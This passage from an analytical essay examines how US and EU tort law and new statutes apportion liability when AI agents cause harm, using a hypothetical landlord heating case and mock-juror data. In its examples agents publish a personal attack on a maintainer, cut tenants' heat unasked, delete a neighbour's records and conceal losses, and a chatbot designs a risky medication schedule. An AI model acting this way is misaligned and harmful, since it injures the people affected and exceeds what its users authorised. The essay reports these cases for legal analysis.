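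In the last case, a software maintainer reported in February 2026 that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after he rejected its code. Its operator had told it to fix bugs and blog about the work, and had not read the post. Yao treats the original instruction as collaborative planning and the writing of the attack as closer to drift. The operator's share of the loss would depend on how much freedom he knowingly gave the agent and whether he ignored warning signs.

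### Missing logs

The company most likely to be sued often controls the log, so Yao would treat missing or selectively kept records as evidence of a defective design. A court could also assume that the missing records would have hurt whoever should have kept them (an adverse inference), or make that party prove its case.

Holding missing records against a company is reasonable if it deleted them after an accident or never kept any. It is harder to justify if the company deleted them at the user's request or under an ordinary privacy policy. If the user runs the agent on his own computer, he may control the log, so missing records should count against him instead.

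The inference can also help the wrong person. Suppose the deployer in version C lost the landlord's messages, and the landlord now says he only asked for a stern letter. A court could fairly assume that the messages would have shown the deployer what the landlord wanted, but it should not let the landlord use their absence to reduce his own share of the loss.

### Where the framework is weak

The user means no harm in any of Yao's four cases, and the framework gives an awkward answer when the user does. In version C, the landlord set the goal, and the log would connect it to the heating. That makes the agent something like an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the methods. But a landlord who says "by any means" has invited the bad methods. A court could hold him liable under the exceptions for clients who order or knowingly approve something dangerous, but the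 result would then depend mostly on those exceptions rather than on the general rule.

The comparison with a frolic is also incomplete. It explains why an employer should not be liable for what a wayward employee does, but the employee is still liable, and an AI agent cannot be held liable. Yao therefore turns to product liability, where the plaintiff again has to show that the system is a product and that it was defective.

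Relying on an agent's recorded subgoals is risky because the model generates them, and they may not accurately describe what produced its behaviour. A developer could also train its agents to record subgoals that connect every action to the user's request, which would make drift hard to find in the log.

Yao acknowledges that nobody has tested the framework against real court decisions, and that users may get used to clicking through confirmation screens. The framework also does not help a victim whose defendant cannot pay, and it does not produce the percentages juries need to divide a loss.

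### Dividing by percentages

In most states, a jury divides the fault among the responsible parties by percentage. The law must also cover cases where the victim was partly at fault or one of the defendants has no money.

Under comparative negligence, the court reduces the victim's damages by her share of the fault, so a tenant who is 10% at fault for a $200,000 loss can recover at most $180,000. Under the older rule of contributory negligence, she recovers nothing if she is even 1% at fault. That rule still applies in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and, for most claims, the District of Columbia, according to *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart by the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer, last updated in June 2026. Ten states, including California, generally reduce the damages however large the victim's share is. Most other states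 bar her claim once her share reaches 50% or, more commonly, exceeds 50%.

When more than one defendant is liable, several liability limits each to its own share of the damages. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full damages from any of them, and a defendant who pays more than its share can usually seek contribution from the others. The difference is greatest when one defendant is insolvent, because the victim loses that defendant's share under several liability, while the other defendants have to cover it under joint and several liability.

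Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018, updated June 2026) lists 14 states with several liability, 7 with joint and several liability and 29 with a mixture. In many of the mixed states, a defendant owes the full amount only if its share of the fault reaches a threshold. In California, each defendant is liable for all of the victim's economic loss, such as medical bills, but only for its own share of non-economic loss, such as pain.

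Under a fault threshold, it matters whose shares of fault are added together. Nguyen and colleagues discuss *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania case in which the jury assigned 45% of the fault to an employer and 19% to its employee. The court added the two shares because the employer was responsible for the employee, and the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold. If courts treated an AI agent as an employee, its company could not stay below a threshold by attributing fault to the agent.

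Outside the United States, a solvent defendant is more likely to owe the full amount. Under English law, each person who wrongfully contributed to an indivisible injury is generally liable for all of it. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers products released from 9 December 2026, applies the same rule to companies responsible for the same damage. It does not reduce their liability because a third party also contributed.

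### Comparing a criminal with a careless company

Assigning percentages of fault to two careless drivers is already hard, and it is much harder to divide fault between a murderer and someone who failed to fix a lock.

In *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, which the Indiana Supreme Court decided in 2013, Joseph Pryor robbed and killed James Santelli in his motel room. The motel's owner, Abu Rahmatullah, had hired Pryor about a month earlier without asking about his criminal record and given him a master keycard. Pryor walked out after two days, and nobody took back or deactivated the card. According to FindLaw, the jury assigned 97% of the fault to Pryor, 2% to Rahmatullah and 1% to Santelli. Indiana uses several liability, so Santelli's estate would have received only $41,400 of the $2.07 million loss.

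Section 14 of the Third Restatement's volume on apportionment would avoid this result. If a party is liable because it failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort, it owes the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Similar reasoning supports the rule that a foreseeable crime is not a superseding cause. Rahmatullah had a duty to protect his guests from criminals, and without section 14 he would pay less for failing in that duty when the criminal's conduct was worse.

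An Indiana appeals court adopted section 14 and concluded that joint and several liability was "appropriate and just" in the case (quoted in the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Santelli v. Rahmatullah*, 2012). The state's Supreme Court disagreed. Indiana's statute required juries to consider intentional as well as careless wrongs, and the court had already held that the statute abolished joint and several liability. The statute also barred contribution, so Rahmatullah could not have recovered any of Pryor's share from him. But the court upheld an order for a new trial on the percentages, because the trial judge had found that the jury's allocation of 97% of the fault to Pryor and 2% to Rahmatullah went against the weight of the evidence.

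Other states are divided. Alaska, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah split fault between intentional and careless wrongdoers. Utah's Supreme Court decided the point in *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), reproduced by Justia. Courts in Florida, Kansas and Tennessee have refused to let careless defendants reduce their liability by blaming a criminal they should have guarded against.

When juries do compare fault, the results can vary widely. A gunman who was never identified shot James Carmichael in the parking lot of an Atlanta pharmacy. The jury awarded $45 million and assigned 95% of the fault to the store, 5% to Carmichael and none to the gunman, according to Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders*. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Georgia Tort Reform Laws Bring Significant Changes* explains that, under a 2025 change to Georgia law, judges in claims over poor security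 on a property must set aside a verdict that does not assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault. Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) adds that the law presumes the criminal should bear most of the fault.

These differences could decide how much OpenAI has to pay over the Florida State University shooting if it loses. Florida normally uses several liability, which means each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, and a jury would presumably assign nearly all the fault to the gunman. But in *Merrill Crossings v. McDonald* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that a negligent defendant can't reduce its liability by shifting fault to a criminal whose act was foreseeable. The legislature has since changed that rule for property owners, though apparently not for other defendants. If the rule still applies to OpenAI, the company could owe the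 victims' full losses.

California is more favourable to careless defendants. In *Weidenfeller v. Star and Garter* (1991), an appeals court let a bar pay only its 20% share of the non-economic loss after somebody attacked a customer in its parking lot. In the suit over Suzanne Adams's death, OpenAI could cite that decision to argue that Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed her, is responsible for most of the non-economic loss. Her estate could reply that ChatGPT helped create his delusions, so a jury should assign OpenAI a larger share than the bar's.

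### Version C in dollars

Suppose a jury finds the landlord 70% at fault and the developer 30%, with no fault on the deployer or the tenant. The landlord is insolvent and uninsured.

- Several liability: the developer pays 30% of $200,000, so the tenant recovers $60,000.
- Joint and several liability: the developer pays the full $200,000. It can claim $140,000 from the landlord in contribution, but he has no money to pay it.

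The tenant therefore loses $140,000 in one state and nothing in another, although the jury made the same findings. In a state where the developer owes the full amount only if its share exceeds 50%, the tenant would again recover $60,000.

Some states reallocate an insolvent defendant's share among the remaining parties in proportion to their fault, including the victim if she was at fault. Suppose the jury decides that the tenant should have gone to stay with her sister once the apartment was freezing, and assigns 10% of the fault to the tenant, 60% to the landlord and 30% to the developer. The table compares what the tenant would recover under different rules.

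| Rule | Tenant not at fault | Tenant 10% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability, comparative negligence | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Joint and several liability, comparative negligence | $200,000 | $180,000 |
| Reallocation of the landlord's share | $200,000 | $150,000 |
| Joint and several liability, contributory negligence | $200,000 | $0 |

The last row shows the law in Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia, which appear on both of Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's lists. In those states, a blameless victim can recover the full loss from the developer even if the landlord is insolvent, but a victim who was slightly careless recovers nothing from the developer.

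Under section 14, a blameless tenant would recover the full $200,000 from the developer even in a state that normally uses several liability, but only if the landlord committed an intentional tort and the developer should have protected her from that specific risk. She would therefore want to prove that the landlord expected the agent to do something unlawful to her. In a state that has rejected section 14, the same evidence could hurt her. If it persuaded the jury to assign the landlord 97% of the fault, as in *Santelli*, the developer would owe her only 3%, or $6,000.

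### When the user is also the victim

In the suicide cases, the chatbot's user is also the person who died, and a jury may have to decide how much of the fault was the user's. Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports that OpenAI pleaded comparative fault in *Raine*, along with misuse and other defences. Comparative fault is easier for OpenAI to argue than the claim that nobody could have foreseen Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, because OpenAI only has to persuade the jury that he was partly responsible.

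In California, finding that the teenager bore a large share of the fault would reduce the family's damages but not end the case. In Florida, the same finding could defeat a similar negligence claim, because a victim who is more than 50% at fault recovers nothing. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor, calls this a "knife-edge problem" in The Wall Street Journal's *Comparative-Negligence Laws & Car-Accident Claims* (2026). Someone who is 49.9% at fault may recover a substantial sum while someone who is 50.1% at fault gets nothing, and no jury can measure a suicidal teenager's responsibility that precisely.

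It is also questionable whether a jury should consider the victim's fault at all in these cases. In *Cowan v. Doering* (1988), a suicidal patient was injured when she jumped from a hospital window. New Jersey's Supreme Court did not let the hospital blame her, because the hospital's duty included preventing her from harming herself. This is much the same idea as section 14, applied to a victim instead of a criminal. A finding that OpenAI had a similar duty would help the Raines, but OpenAI does not have custody of its users as a hospital does of its patients. A court that did compare fault would normally judge Adam against a reasonable 16-year-old, not a reasonable adult.

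Other victims were not trying to harm themselves but trusted the chatbot. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI over her death. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegation that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive. In Yao's terms, she was carrying out the AI's advice, so her share of the loss should depend on whether ChatGPT made its uncertainty clear and told her to consult a doctor. A general disclaimer at the bottom of the screen would be weak evidence against her if the schedule looked as if a neurologist had written it.

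### How mock jurors divided the blame

Jurors may also want to blame the AI system, which cannot pay anybody. Real verdict forms do not list it, so they cannot show where that blame ends up. Nguyen and colleagues designed their November 2026 experiment to find out, and recruited their 199 mock jurors through Prolific, an online research platform. Each participant judged two of four scenarios, which produced 398 records. The victim lost $100,000 in each scenario:

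- Fake kidnapping: a fan posts cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer uses one to convince her husband that she has been kidnapped.
- Weight-loss plan: a man with a kidney condition ignores the warning on an AI-generated diet and follows a friend's advice to fast as well.
- Leaked manuscript: an editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers.
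- Data loss: a restaurant owner tells an agent to fix his slow website, and it deletes a neighbour's business records from their shared server.

In phase 1, participants divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. In phase 2, they divided it again without the AI, after the researchers told them that it was not a legal person and could not bear fault. In phase 3, participants learned how their percentages would affect payments. A third of them, on average, learned comparative negligence and several liability, which have no thresholds. For the others, the researchers replaced one of these rules with a threshold rule, such as contributory negligence or joint and several liability. A live calculator showed all participants what each party would pay or receive.

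Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both scenarios, 69 (36%) assigned some fault to the AI in at least one. Participants did this more often when the deployer had contributed to the harm. They assigned the AI some fault in about 40% of the manuscript records and 37% of the data-loss records, compared with 16% for the kidnapping and 10% for the diet.

Altogether, 97 records blamed the AI. How often that blame then shifted to the victim or user depends on the measure. Suppose a participant first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. If the deployer should absorb the AI's whole share, its new share should be 55%. By that standard, blame shifted to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 records, or 73%. But a participant might simply scale up the other shares, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. By that standard, blame shifted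 in 26 of 95 records, or 27%. (Two participants had blamed only the AI, which left nothing to scale up.)

The lower figure is better evidence that jurors move blame towards the victim or user, because the higher one assumes that all of the AI's blame belongs to the deployer. But even 27% matters to the people affected. One participant who started with those percentages changed them to 25% for the victim, 30% for the deployer and 45% for the user. Under comparative negligence, that change would reduce the victim's maximum recovery from $90,000 to $75,000.

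Participants responded little to the thresholds. Only 10 of the 258 records in the threshold groups crossed the relevant line in phase 3, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned about any threshold. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. Together, they made an outcome on the victim's side of the line 3.9 percentage points more likely (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). A few participants changed their answers just enough to cross the line. One lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which allowed the victim to recover damages, but gave almost the same explanation as before.

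Real juries may respond more than the mock jurors did to a rule that bars the claim when the victim's share exceeds 50%. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Eli Best and John Donohue, which found that juries in states with such a rule were less likely to put the victim's share above 50%. The study was observational, so other differences between the states could explain some of the gap. But real jurors also deliberate together and see the injured person, whereas the mock jurors, who all had at least a bachelor's degree, answered a survey alone.

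Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislatures could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable for unintentional harms, without much risk that jurors would invent fault to reach a rich company. Their experiment gives this some support. Most participants who learned about joint and several liability had assigned the deployer no fault in phase 2, and only two of them changed their answer in phase 3. But the researchers did not say whether the user could afford to pay, and jurors would be most tempted to blame the company if they knew that he could not. Joint and several liability also would not help a victim when blame shifts to her, since it does not restore what she loses through her own share of fault. Legislatures could also choose a different rule, as Colorado has for some discrimination claims.

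The experiment tested only unintentional harms. The kidnapping scenario includes a deliberate criminal, but the police never found him and participants could not assign him any fault. The results therefore do not show how jurors would treat a user like the landlord in version C. Jurors might be so angry with him that they hardly blame the agent. That would leave little blame to shift, but it could also leave the developer with a very small share.

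## What would new and proposed statutes change?

What the tenant recovers in version C depends heavily on rules that vary by state and that a legislature can replace by statute. Lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have tried four approaches to AI: barring a defence, making claims easier to prove, holding developers responsible for what their models do, and shielding developers from some claims. One bill can combine several of these. The most ambitious, from Rhode Island, would expand developers' liability in one clause and reduce it in another.

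### Closing off a defence

California's AB 316, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system autonomously caused the harm (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The plaintiff must still prove whatever defect, carelessness or intent her claim requires.

In the best-known attempt at this defence, Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after his flight. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$812. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cited the case in *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis written before the bill passed, but knew of no defendant who had won with the defence.

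Supporters of California's AB 316 wanted to bar defendants from arguing that an AI caused harm autonomously before anyone tried that defence. A sponsor, the Organization for Social Media Safety, argued that families should not have to wait decades while companies tested new legal theories. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who introduced the bill, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" when the governor signed it (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available (California Legislature, *AB 316*, 2025). Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present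 evidence that somebody else was at fault.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", and its narrowness seems more important. A developer can no longer argue that its agent acted on its own, but it can still use much of the same evidence to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The law's main effect is probably to stop a developer from treating its agent's unexpected decision as a superseding cause, as a stranger's crime might be.

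AB 316 also does little about misuse. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the company blames Adam Raine's use of ChatGPT, not ChatGPT's autonomy, and the statute does not bar that argument. The statute may matter more in the suit over the Hugging Face intrusion, where no outside user was involved.

### Making claims easier to prove

California's SB 243, which took effect the same day, lets some chatbot users sue without proving a defect. It applies to companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. The operator must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human, and must take reasonable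 measures against sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Under SB 243, the plaintiff does not have to show that the operator wanted or expected harm, and the statute has no special defence for misuse. But the operator's duty is to maintain a protocol, so a company whose chatbot recommended a crisis line 100 times and still encouraged the user's plans could argue that it had one. The statute also came too late to apply to Adam Raine's death in April 2025, and OpenAI could dispute whether a general-purpose chatbot is a companion. An earlier version would also have restricted unpredictable rewards and required annual audits, but the legislature dropped both requirements before passing it.

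The federal AI LEAD Act would reach much further. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced it in September 2025, and PolicySoup's *AI LEAD Act* (2025), a bill tracker, lists it as still in committee. The U.S. Congress' *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would make every AI system a product, which would end the argument over whether ChatGPT is a service. An injured person could sue the developer in federal court on any of four grounds:

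- The developer carelessly designed the system.
- It carelessly failed to give adequate instructions or warnings.
- The system did not live up to an express promise.
- The system was in a defective condition that made it unreasonably dangerous, however careful the developer had been.

Several of the bill's definitions address problems that courts have struggled with. "Design" includes the choice of training data, testing, and "unexpected skills or behaviors" that appear in the system, so a plaintiff could challenge inadequate testing without describing it as part of a blueprint. "Harm" includes emotional distress and financial injury, which would help the customer of a fraudulent agent, whose loss is purely economic.

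The fourth ground makes the developer liable for a defect that is dangerous when people use or misuse the system "in a reasonably foreseeable manner". This is close to existing product law, so user misuse would not automatically defeat a claim. The bill also lets a court infer a defect from the kind of accident that happened, and its wording on this point is nearly the same as that of section 3 of the Third Restatement.

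The bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who operates an AI system for personal or commercial purposes, so the term covers ordinary users as well as businesses. A deployer would be liable as if it were the developer if it substantially modifies the system, or if it "intentionally misuses" the system contrary to its intended use and so causes the harm. A careless user would not be liable under the bill, and the court would have to dismiss him from the case if the developer was also a defendant and could pay. But if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the plaintiff could recover from the deployer whatever the developer would have owed.

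Much then depends on the system's intended use. If the developer has not specified one, courts would infer it from the developer's target market and how it distributed the system. A company could therefore define the intended uses narrowly, hoping that more of its customers would count as misusers. This would help it less than it might expect, because foreseeable misuse does not excuse the developer either. The bill also makes contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit liability.

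Supporters cite the bill's findings that product liability rewards safety and that a federal framework would make outcomes more predictable. The second claim is open to doubt. Plaintiffs who allege a careless design must normally identify a reasonable alternative, but it is unclear whether those who allege a "defective condition" must do so. Where both developer and deployer are at fault, each may be "jointly and severally liable" for the portion of the harm it caused. Joint and several liability normally means liability for the whole loss, so a court would have to decide whether each is liable for all of the harm or only its own portion. Critics can also point to the definition of an AI system, which is broad enough to include a fairly simple scoring program.

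The bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could keep stronger protections. The Illinois General Assembly is considering its own version, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act* (2026), which would make a deployer liable for intentionally misusing a system contrary to the developer's express warranty.

### Proof in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is already law and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Like the AI LEAD Act, it treats software as a product, including software that people use over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A model released in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive until its developer substantially modifies it.

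Under the directive, the claimant must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and whether it can keep learning after release. Compensation covers physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the directive would not help the customer of the fraudulent agent.

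The changes to proof matter more for AI than the definition of a defect. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works to benefit from this rule. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

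BEUC, the main European consumer organisation, wanted to go further and make companies prove that their products were safe. Industry groups objected that the presumptions already came close to that. The text falls between these positions. A chatbot's subtly bad advice is not an obvious malfunction, so the claimant would still have to show that a defect was likely. Companies also kept a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may remove it. A developer could use this defence when a model does something that no existing test would have revealed.

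Under the directive, judges deciding what people are entitled to expect of a product consider foreseeable misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a lapse of concentration or a child's mistake. A deliberate crime is harder to fit into that description, so the manufacturer may be able to argue that the product was not defective. But once a claimant establishes a defect, the manufacturer can reduce what it owes her only if she was at fault herself, not because a third party contributed to the harm.

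In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a companion law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts presume a causal link between a defendant's carelessness and what an AI system did or failed to do, and let claimants seek evidence about high-risk systems. Supporters argued that victims would otherwise face 27 sets of national rules. Critics thought a second liability law was unnecessary alongside the revised Product Liability Directive and the AI Act. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Without the directive, somebody who wants to sue a careless user of AI, or to recover a purely financial loss, still has to rely on national law.

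### Holding developers responsible for what the model did

Two state laws already describe models' behaviour in terms of human crimes. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act in March, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the largest developers to publish plans for managing "catastrophic risk". Under the definition in the California State Assembly's *SB 53*, an incident must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. One way a model can contribute to such an incident is by doing something, without meaningful human oversight, that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. New York uses the same definition, according to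 Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

Neither law gives victims a new right to sue. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply when a company fails to publish or report required information, makes a false statement or violates its own safety framework. The definition is also incomplete, because murder and theft require particular mental states and neither law explains how to decide whether a model had an equivalent one.

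The original RAISE Act limited when harm caused by an "intervening human actor" counted as a result of the developer's activities. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, which reproduces the clause, the activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, and the person's conduct had to be foreseeable as a *probable* consequence of them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* adds that the harm also had to be reasonably preventable, and notes that SB 53 has no such limits.

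The word "probable" would have excluded many cases. A developer with millions of users can foresee that somebody will plan an attack, but an attack is hardly the probable consequence of any one user's conversations. The final definition omits the clause, and the 2026 text instead provides that nothing in it stops a large developer from arguing that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible.

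Both laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly available elsewhere in a substantially similar form. OpenAI makes a similar point about ChatGPT's answers to the alleged Florida State University gunman. But the exclusion only limits what counts as a catastrophic risk under these laws, and New York's law expressly leaves other legal duties intact.

The Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 8052* (2026) would make a developer strictly liable for an injury if its AI system did something that would be negligence, an intentional tort or a crime if an adult of sound mind had done it. Defamation is the only exception. Representative Lauren Carson and three colleagues introduced the bill in February 2026. A Senate committee had earlier held a previous version for further study, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 358* (2025). As of early December, there were no reports that the 2026 bill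 had passed.

Under H 8052, the court presumes that an AI system had the mental state required for liability if a person who did the same things in similar circumstances would have had it. The developer can rebut the presumption, but not by arguing that AI systems are incapable of mental states. If an AI sales agent concealed a business's losses from a customer, the customer could therefore recover from the developer, unless the developer showed that the agent had made the equivalent of an honest mistake.

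The sponsors of the 2025 version, Senator Victoria Gu and Representative Carson, presented it as a narrow measure for harm "that the user never intended", in Gu's words (What's Up Newp, 2025). H 8052 keeps this limit. It applies strict liability only if the user did not intend the system's conduct and neither the user nor any company that modified the system caused that conduct through carelessness.

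That makes the bill poorly suited to mixed cases. If a user's carelessness contributed even slightly to what the system did, the developer's strict liability would drop from the full loss to nothing. Ordinarily, a jury could instead divide the fault, assigning 5% to the user and 95% to the developer. A plaintiff using the new claim would also probably have to prove that the user and the intermediary companies had been careful, which would undermine any claim against them.

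TechNet opposes the bill for other reasons. In *HB 8052*, a letter to the committee on the group's behalf, Gilrein (2026) argues that legislatures usually reserve strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, and that it would expose people who openly release a model to claims over uses they neither know about nor control. Gilrein also calls the presumption about mental states an "unworkable legal fiction", because AI systems produce outputs from statistical patterns and have no intentions.

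The objection about open release is strong because the bill counts anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model as a developer and has no exception for those who give it away. The objection to the fiction is less convincing. A jury can decide what intent the same actions would show in a human without believing that the machine has any, just as it can compare a company's conduct with a reasonable person's. The comparison will be difficult when a model does something no human would do, but a developer could point that out in rebuttal.

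Gilrein also complains that the bill's two defences are vague. They are, but they may harm plaintiffs more than TechNet's members. A developer has an "absolute defense" if the model met the standard of care for humans who perform the same function. It has another if the model merely lacked the ability to do what the user reasonably expected and its conduct would not have been tortious in a human. In the Rhode Island General Assembly's *H 5224* (2025), the second defence applied only to strict liability. The 2026 version extends both defences to liability under the common law and existing statutes.

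This change could remove claims that people already have. In Ramakrishnan's example of the suicidal user who talks to two of a company's models, the second model's answer may be reasonable in isolation. The company could then raise the absolute defence, even if it was careless not to connect the conversations. That would defeat the existing negligence claim, because courts would assess the model's conduct rather than the company's. The drafters may not have intended this. The defences also refer to a "covered model", a term the bill never defines.

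Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence better accounts for a model's benefits to the public. Rhode Island's approach would give victims more certainty when everyone else has been careful, but it would help them less when both the developer and the user have been careless, which may well be the more common situation.

### Shielding developers

Colorado's new law protects developers from one kind of claim over other people's misuse. The governor signed it on 14 May 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). It applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a broader 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems, as Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) explains. The new law covers software that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about matters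 such as jobs, housing, loans and health care.

The liability rules in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) apply only to claims of unlawful discrimination. Courts divide liability between the developer and the deployer according to their relative fault. Existing discrimination law still determines what mental state, if any, the claimant must prove. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the software in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for".

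Suppose a landlord buys a program that predicts whether applicants will pay their rent, and uses it to guess their ethnicity from their names. If the developer never suggested this use, it would not be liable under the act. If its sales staff demonstrated the use, the developer would share liability even if its manual prohibited it. The act's reference to marketing and configuration makes it harder for a company to avoid liability through written prohibitions alone.

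Under the act's own rules, developers are "shielded from liability for off-label deployer uses" (Holland & Knight, 2026). But the act preserves any separate liability under state law, and complying with it is no defence to other claims. It also provides that using automated technology does not excuse a company from its legal obligations, which is close to California's approach in AB 316.

Colorado's law generally voids contract terms that would make a developer or deployer pay for the other's discrimination. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the two can settle between themselves who bears a loss, because both are usually corporations able to negotiate. Colorado evidently did not want them to do so for discrimination. The law also requires both to keep compliance records for at least three years, which may help a claimant show how the deployer was using the software.

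The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give AI developers immunity from civil claims over errors their systems make when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use them in work for clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish, and keep up to date, documents describing how it designed and tested the system, what the system is for and where it is known to fail. The immunity would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct. The bill has not become law.

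Lummis mainly argues that professionals should remain responsible for their own advice but need to know what their tools can do. A lawyer who files invented citations after reading a warning about them is a good example. The bill works less well when the professional has done nothing wrong. Suppose a radiologist reasonably relies on a system that misses a tumour because its developer tested it carelessly, but not recklessly. The patient could not sue the developer, because it had disclosed the system's weaknesses, even though the patient never had a chance to read the disclosure. A claim against the radiologist would probably fail too.

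California's SB 813 would give developers weaker protection than the RISE Act. The California Senate Judiciary Committee described it in June 2025 as a pending bill that would presume a developer was not liable if a state-approved private body had certified its model. An injured person could overcome that presumption with evidence, but could not defeat the RISE Act's immunity even with strong evidence of ordinary carelessness.

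### The heating case under the new rules

Most of these measures would not help the tenant. SB 243 is about companion chatbots, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are about much larger disasters, and a landlord is not the kind of professional the RISE Act covers. Colorado's rules might apply if the landlord had used the agent to decide whom to evict and it had discriminated against her, but they would not apply to the cold. The table shows who would have to pay under the other measures. It refers to the developer and deployer as "the companies" where the result is the same for both.

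| Measure | A: landlord orders the heat cut | B: agent cuts it unasked | C: landlord says "by any means" |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316 (in force) | Landlord, plus the companies if she proves a defect or carelessness | The companies, if she proves a defect or carelessness | Landlord and the companies, with the same proof against the companies |
| AI LEAD Act (proposed) | Landlord, plus the companies if the agent was defective and the misuse foreseeable | The companies, if the agent was defective | The companies if the agent was defective, and perhaps the landlord |
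| H 8052 (proposed) | Landlord, plus the companies under existing law | Developer, unless the landlord or deployer was careless | Landlord, plus the companies under existing law |
| EU directive (from 9 December 2026) | Landlord under national law, plus the companies if the agent was defective | The companies, if the agent was defective | The companies for the full loss if the agent was defective, plus the landlord under national law |

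Under the AI LEAD Act, the business that sells the heating agent would probably count as a developer, because it designs and produces an AI system. The landlord would be the deployer. In version C, he would be liable only if "by any means" amounted to intentional misuse of the agent. If a court found him merely careless, it would have to dismiss him from the federal claim as long as the companies could pay. If it found that he had misused the agent, it would have to interpret the confusing sentence about joint liability. If the landlord were insolvent and 70% at fault, the tenant would recover $60,000 on one reading of that sentence and $200,000 on the other.

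Rhode Island's bill is designed for cases like Version B, since a caretaker who secretly left an occupied apartment without heat would clearly be committing a tort. The developer could still point out that the deployer never set a minimum temperature. If that was careless and led to what the agent did, strict liability would not apply, and the tenant would have to bring an ordinary claim against one or both companies. A broken sensor might help the developer even more, because a caretaker who trusted a normal-looking thermometer may not have been negligent, and the developer could then raise its absolute defence against every claim.

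The EU directive would make the largest difference in version C. A tenant in Lyon would have to show that an agent which freezes people to carry out an order lacks the safety she is entitled to expect. The deployer, as manufacturer of the agent, would reply that the landlord had invited extreme measures. If she succeeded, the landlord's 70% share of the fault would not reduce her compensation, and the companies would bear the risk that the landlord could not repay them. The model's developer could also be liable if the model itself was defective. In version A, she would have more trouble proving that the agent was defective, because a court might decide that nobody is entitled to expect an agent to refuse its owner's explicit order.

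## What does each rule reward developers for doing?

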